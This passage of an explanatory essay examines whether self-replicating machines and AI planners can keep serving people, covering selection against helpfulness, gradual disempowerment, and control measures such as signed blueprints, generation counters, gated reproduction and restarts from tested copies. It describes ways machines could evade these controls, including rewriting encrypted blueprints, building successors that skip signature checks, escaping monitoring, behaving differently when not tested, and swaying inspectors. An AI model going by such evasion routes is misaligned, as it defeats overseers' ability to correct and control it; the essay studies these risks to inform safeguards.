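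Suppose the penalties work and nearly all machines help, but people then lose control over copying. If people no longer reward help in any way, helpful machines lose ground by a factor of about 1 − c in each generation. At a cost of 5% and 50 machine generations per human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-serving machines falls to

0.95^50 = 0.08

of its original value within one human generation. Past training or breeding makes no difference to this rate. It affects only how many helpful machines there are at the start.

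The decline can also be slow. In three simulated cases where people still repaired helpful machines preferentially, an average of at least 87% of machine activity was helpful over the first human generation after control ended. Selection would eventually reduce this to between 20% and 48%, but approaching those levels took 12 to 45 human generations. Good behaviour for several decades would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

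This erosion requires some machines to be less helpful than others, because selection can't spread a type that doesn't exist. Lo and Zhao prove that when selection favours no helping at all, the least helpful type still present takes over. If people had removed every self-serving lineage before giving up control, and the machines then copied their blueprints exactly, the helpful machines would have no rivals. But one retraining or redesign could create a rival, and by then nobody would be able to remove it.

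People may lose control without deciding to give it up. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance argument to people who keep the ability to manage without AI. If AI fails badly in 3% of human generations, and staying independent reduces people's growth by 30%, selection favours independence in only 10% of people (3/30). This share shrinks as machines become more reliable. Selection among people is too slow to matter here, but a government could follow the same logic within a few years and cut funding for training engineers whom nobody had needed for decades.

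### Institutions that stop needing people

Companies and governments might stop supporting people even if no machine changed its goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't run without them. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines do the work, wages disappear, and firms have less reason to make what former workers want.

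Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need healthy, educated citizens to tax, and soldiers and police willing to follow orders. A government that lived off machine-run mines and factories would need neither. It might have to choose between repairing a hospital and building another power station to keep up with a rival country, and its machines would carry out either decision.

Error correction would not prevent this, because it could happen even if every blueprint were perfect. Inspecting the machines would reveal nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also think that the obvious remedies move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes machines and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they do depend on a state that no longer needs them.

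They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford the basics. An infrastructure could go on supporting people throughout relative disempowerment, but having lost their influence, they might have no means of preventing absolute disempowerment.

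Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little political power, which looks like relative but not absolute disempowerment. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a state loses one reason to depend on its citizens. But all these countries still need people to staff their ministries, armies and hospitals, so they can't show what would happen if a state needed nobody.

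A serious objection is that somebody would presumably still own the machines. Shareholders today seldom understand their companies' decisions, but they receive dividends and spend them as they like. If that continued, power would be more likely to end up with a small group of owners than with no human at all. Such a group could support everyone cheaply, since the basics would take only a small share of a much larger economy's output, but whether it did would depend on its goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may also lose control in practice, because machines would make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to oversee.

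The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People form movements, go to court and fight over new technology. They also often act on what they expect to happen. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who fear losing their influence could restrict AI long before they lose it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

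This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway voters and governments, and they don't work out when resistance would succeed. Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed either. Power-station workers can black out a city today by going on strike, but people would lose that kind of power once machines had replaced them. They could bargain much more effectively for a legal right to a share of the machines' output while the machines still depended on their work.

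## Can replicating machines adapt without losing their purpose?

Replicating machines could probably adapt for a long time without losing their purpose if people, or software that people had good reason to trust, approved every change before the machines copied it. Engineers know several ways to stop machines from evolving on their own. Each makes the machines somewhat less independent, and none works well for planning software, which has to learn in order to do its job.

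A system that never changes will eventually meet conditions it can't handle. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle discuss, a network of automatic factories keeps producing after a war because nobody can tell it that the war is over. The factories have kept their original purpose and are using up the planet's minerals to serve it.

How much growth replicating machines lose by keeping an old blueprint depends on how much conditions have changed. Suppose a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model, where only one of two choices succeeds in each generation, builds 90% of its factories for wet conditions and 10% for dry ones. That is the best mix when nine generations in ten are wet. If only eight in ten are wet, the lineage multiplies about 4% more slowly per generation than it would with the best mix. If only half are wet, it multiplies 40% more slowly. Small mismatches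 slow growth only slightly, so people would often have time to revise a blueprint. A system that revised its own blueprint wouldn't have to wait for them, but it might also change its purpose.

### Keeping something essential elsewhere

The simplest safeguard is to let only a few machines replicate. Freitas and Merkle propose keeping replicators inside factories, where they would make simpler products that can't copy themselves. An infrastructure would lose little, since a water pump doesn't need its own blueprint or the tools to build another pump. But the factories that make the pumps could still evolve.

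Ellery and Eiben propose several layers of protection for a self-copying industry on the Moon. The strictest is a central factory that builds every machine. People could inspect its output and stop all reproduction by shutting it down, but the industry would no longer grow exponentially. In the lunar plan, each machine makes two copies of itself, which gives about two million machines after 13 generations. A central factory that made 10,000 machines a year would need 200 years to match that, so Ellery and Eiben consider this layer impractical. It would suit a finished infrastructure better than a growing one, because two million machines that last 20 years need only 100,000 replacements a year.

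In a milder version, the machines build nearly everything themselves but depend on a central supply of a few ingredients. Besides the salt from Earth, Ellery and Eiben propose controlling the Moon's supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the machines need to make motor magnets, tool steel and vacuum tubes. Salt wouldn't work as a control on Earth because the sea is full of it, but advanced chips might.

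Relying on an ingredient that people can withhold also leaves the machines vulnerable to accidental shortages. If they keep two years' supply of chips in case the chip factory breaks down, people who want to stop them may have to wait two years. Even without a stockpile, machines already at work would keep running until their own chips failed. Ellery and Eiben add that central supply points would become traffic bottlenecks as the machines multiplied.

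Machines could also receive their instructions by broadcast instead of carrying them on board. In von Neumann's design, a parent passes its blueprint to its offspring, including any errors. With a broadcast, every machine builds from the same original instructions. A machine that received the signal incorrectly might build a faulty copy, but if that copy worked at all, it would build the next one from the correct signal. Freitas and Merkle think that broadcast instructions and "vitamins" remove almost any possibility of replication outside a controlled setting. But every machine would then depend on the transmitter. A solar storm that disabled it would stop machines everywhere from building replacements, and a forged instruction would reach all of them at once.

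A limit on generations would contain any mutant that appeared. Ellery and Eiben suggest a counter like the one that stops most human cells from dividing indefinitely. If each machine makes two copies and the counter has five generations left, a mutant can leave at most 62 descendants. The counter needs strong protection against errors, because a mutant that reset it would escape the limit. People would have to start new lineages from the archived blueprint, which would be a convenient time to improve the design. But if they forgot, or a war prevented them, the machines would die out and the water supply would stop.

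Ellery and Eiben would also let machines receive messages but not send them to each other, so that they couldn't pool their computing power, which would also make it harder for a harmful program to spread. But a robot that can't transmit can't report its own faults or warn others about a landslide. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) worry instead that evolving robots might stop sharing data and so escape monitoring. They suggest putting a recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder. If inspectors collected the recordings by hand, they could monitor the robots without giving them a way to exchange code.

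### Blueprints that fail when they change

Freitas and Merkle helped to draft the Foresight Guidelines of 1999–2000, which are safety rules for molecular-scale machines. Under these rules, a replicator that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. In an ordinary file, a flipped bit changes one instruction or number, and the machine may go on working. Encryption can make every bit of the readable blueprint depend on every bit of the stored one, so that a single flipped bit in the stored copy makes about half of the readable bits wrong and the machine can't build anything. Engineers would have to choose the method carefully, because with some common kinds of encryption, a flipped bit in the stored file changes only the matching bit in the readable one.

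This would remedy the weakness of von Neumann's component D, because an error in the software for a water plant would also destroy the instructions for copying. However, every uncorrected error would be fatal, so the machines would still need error correction. With five-way voting and a blueprint of 10^12 bits, only about one new machine in 100,000 would fail.

Encryption doesn't stop a machine from deliberately redesigning itself. The machine needs a key to decrypt its blueprint before using it, and the usual encryption for stored files uses the same key to encrypt. If its planning software calculated that a factory without a water plant would score higher, the machine could decrypt the blueprint, delete the plant and encrypt the new version. The altered blueprint would be as valid as the original, and the encryption would protect it equally well against random errors.

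Digital signatures are a partial remedy. People would keep a secret key that signs blueprints, and the machines would carry a public key that can only check signatures, so a machine couldn't sign a changed blueprint. It might still build successors that didn't check signatures, so the check belongs in a part that the machine can't make, such as a chip from a factory that people control.

Ellery and Eiben also raise the possibility of replicators so brittle that every mutation breaks them. An experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models* came close to this. Each small model wrote out a 1,791-byte program that trained its successor. Over three generations, 43 of 60 copies of the program were exact and 17 contained errors, all of them fatal. But when the program also included 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer copies but never runs, a model with an altered word in a comment could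 still reproduce, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the alteration. Real industrial software contains plenty of text and code that seldom or never runs, where errors could survive in the same way. Seventeen failures are also weak evidence that every error in the original program is fatal, because even if one in ten were survivable, there would be a 17% chance of seeing none in 17.

Designers who suppress mutation also give up the machines' ability to evolve, as the JohnnyVon simulation shows. Its small machines drift in a liquid and join into strands. A strand copies itself by attracting loose machines of matching types, which form a second strand alongside it. In the first version, the reach of the attraction varied, so machines occasionally joined by accident. These accidents let strands evolve to a limited extent and let replicators appear without a starting strand. Ewaschuk and Turney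 (2005), in *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes*, then rebuilt the simulation as a model of manufacturing, where mutation is usually a nuisance.

In JohnnyVon 2.0, the reach of the attraction is constant, and a badly bent strand can't pick up new parts. If a bond breaks unexpectedly, the strand normally "shatters" into loose machines that other strands can use. Ewaschuk and Turney found that shattering was fairly rare, though they couldn't rule out every copying error. The strands now fold into triangles, squares and other shapes that join into a mesh, but they no longer evolve in any useful way, so a person has to supply a different starting strand to get a different mesh. A real factory could do the same as the shattering rule by scrapping any robot that failed inspection. If 1% failed, it would lose only about 1% of its output.

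### Learning without changing aims

Ellery and Eiben would permanently set the connections in each machine's neural network so that it couldn't learn while operating. They admit this is difficult even with very simple circuits, because no two come out of the factory exactly alike and each needs some adjustment. Software that plans for a whole industry would have to learn far more, such as where ore is running out and which crops fail in a drought.

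Forethought's study of lock-in treats a system that keeps its goals in a separate file as the easy case. The planner described earlier, which gives 10 points for delivering people's water and 1 for each new factory, could work this way. It could learn better ways to find leaks without changing those numbers, and error correction would protect the file.

Even then, the meaning of a goal could shift. Suppose the planner learns to estimate deliveries from the flow at the pumps, which is easier to measure than the flow at people's taps. If a third of the water leaks out, the planner will count all of it as delivered even though only two-thirds reaches the taps. Forethought considers changes in the concepts behind a goal especially difficult to handle.

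In the hard case, the software's aims are mixed in with everything else it has learned, rather than stored in a separate file. This is true of today's AI models, whose aims are mixed into their weights, and people's values likewise seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Any new training could therefore affect the software's aims. Forethought thinks such drift might be extremely rare, but small risks add up. If software learns every day and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of its aims shifting, the chance of at least one shift is 31% after ten years and 84% after fifty.

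Forethought proposes regularly returning to earlier versions of the software. If an institution restarted it from a tested copy every morning, the daily risk would stay at 1 in 10,000. For jobs that require longer experience, copies that had learned less would supervise and block anything catastrophic. For an important decision in a new situation, the institution would start several copies of the original, brief them in different ways, and let them discuss the question and vote. If each of nine copies had an independent 1% chance of misjudging the case because of its briefing, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million decisions.

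But the copies might not be independent. If the current planner has drifted and supplies the facts for all nine briefings, all nine copies may reach the same wrong answer. Forethought suggests letting some copies decide how to brief the others, which would help only if those copies had another source of facts.

A preserved version could also mistake learning for drift. Suppose an institution had stored a planner in 1930, and in 1980 its successor wanted to ban chlorofluorocarbons from refrigerators. The older planner might think its successor didn't care whether people's food spoiled. Forethought would count the change as drift if the older version, after hearing an accurate summary of the newer one's reasoning, was confident that the newer one had broken a rule the older one never wanted broken. This test might work for refrigerators, but after several centuries of change, the older version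 might have to learn so much to understand the question that its own aims would shift.

Testing is also limited because nobody can stage a real famine across a continent, and a system that could tell a real famine from a test might behave differently in the real one. Forethought proposes extra supervision whenever a situation has no precedent, along with tools for reading what the system is computing. An institution that was still worried could avoid any idea that made its AI systems disagree, or halt technical progress, but it would then again have a system that can't cope with new conditions. Frequent restarts might also be morally wrong if AI systems have interests of their own.

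Forethought concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could remove nearly all drift that came from within. This is plausible for the case it has in mind, an institution that has no serious rivals and can run slow and expensive checks. But the method depends on the original version having the right aims, and Forethought accepts that nobody yet knows how to ensure this.

### Gating reproduction

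Someone has to decide which changes the machines may copy. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose "gating" replication so that people control which AI systems make copies. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want this control to be centralised, absolute and complete. They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the pressures on AI systems so that selection doesn't favour deception.

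Rana and Singh reply that regulators couldn't enforce such a gate without clear thresholds. They would require developers of powerful agents to record the ancestry of each version, including its instructions, memories, tools and any models merged into it. No agent could acquire its own cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Each version would carry a revocable signature and have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

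Eiben and colleagues propose a reproduction centre that would check each blueprint before building the robot and test each robot before releasing it. They warn against relying on values designers build into the first robots, because these can change over the generations like any other feature. The centre would have to check that every new robot still had those values.

Absolute control is probably unattainable, but even imperfect inspection can stop a mutant with a small advantage, as long as the inspectors keep changing their methods as mutants evolve to evade them. Ellery and Eiben therefore overstate the problem when they write that "partial control is no control" because it creates an illusion of safety.

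Developers, cloud companies and governments would all have to enforce the gate, and each has a reason to be lax. Developers want to release improvements before their rivals do. Cloud companies earn money from whoever rents their computers, and a government that slows its industry may fall behind another country. At the growth rates in Binder's model, a country that took half a year to inspect each new factory would have an economy about a third smaller after two years than that of a rival that inspected nothing.

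The Foresight Guidelines were meant to change these incentives. Developers who followed them could get cheaper insurance, while those who refused would have less access to technology and markets. That works only if the developers who refuse depend on others, and a nearly self-sufficient industry would depend very little on outside technology or markets.

Freitas and Merkle's account of what happened next is not encouraging. In 2000 the nanotechnology company Zyvex became the first to support the guidelines. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, but the final law provided only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps a bit too cautious, but pointed out that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the early rules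 on genetic engineering.

Imposing rules too late could be much worse than having to relax them later. Müller and colleagues note that before the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close the danger from AI is, but he observes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated.

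The staff who run the gate may also be a weak point. Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots could evolve features that people find lovable, such as big eyes or appealing sounds. Staff might then let those robots make extra copies, or hesitate to shut down the reproduction centre. The robots that staff liked best would leave more copies, so these features could spread without the robots intending it.

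### One system or many?

Inspectors could control one coordinated system more easily than many competing ones, because central planning removes most of the competition between factories. Without rivals, there is less need to rush inspections. Forethought adds that if parts of a system interpreted its goals separately, they might develop slightly different values and come into conflict.

The disadvantage is that one mistake could affect everyone. Forethought would use several interpreters of the system's goals so that no single interpreter could ruin it, but is unsure whether hackers could do worldwide damage in such a centralised world. We can compare one system for the whole world with ten equal regional systems, where every system has an independent 1% chance per century of failing beyond repair.

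| | One world system | Ten regional systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some people lose support | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that everyone loses support | 1% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Average share of people who lose support | 1% | 1% |

Dividing the system almost always leaves someone able to help the people who lose support, though it doesn't reduce their average number. If one region's system failed, the other nine could make up for it by each producing 11% more. But if all ten ran the same planning software, a single flaw could stop them all, and the chance of total failure might be close to 1% again.

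Competition between the regions would bring selection back. A regional system that kept for itself the tenth of its resources meant for people would start with a tenth of the world's machines and reach half in about 21 generations, compared with 197 for the one-in-a-billion mutant in the earlier example. Such a change could begin in far fewer places, but the other regions would be under pressure to copy it.

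A compromise would be several systems that can't compete for resources. Each would have a fixed share of land, ore and energy, however fast it could grow. People would also need to limit the total the systems use together. In "Autofac", each factory has exclusive use of one part of the planet, but nobody has limited what the network as a whole can consume.

Separate systems would also let people test changes, for example by trying a new blueprint in one region for ten years while the other nine kept the old one. A ten-year trial would be fast enough to respond to a slowly drying climate, but a new crop disease could reach all ten regions before the trial ended.
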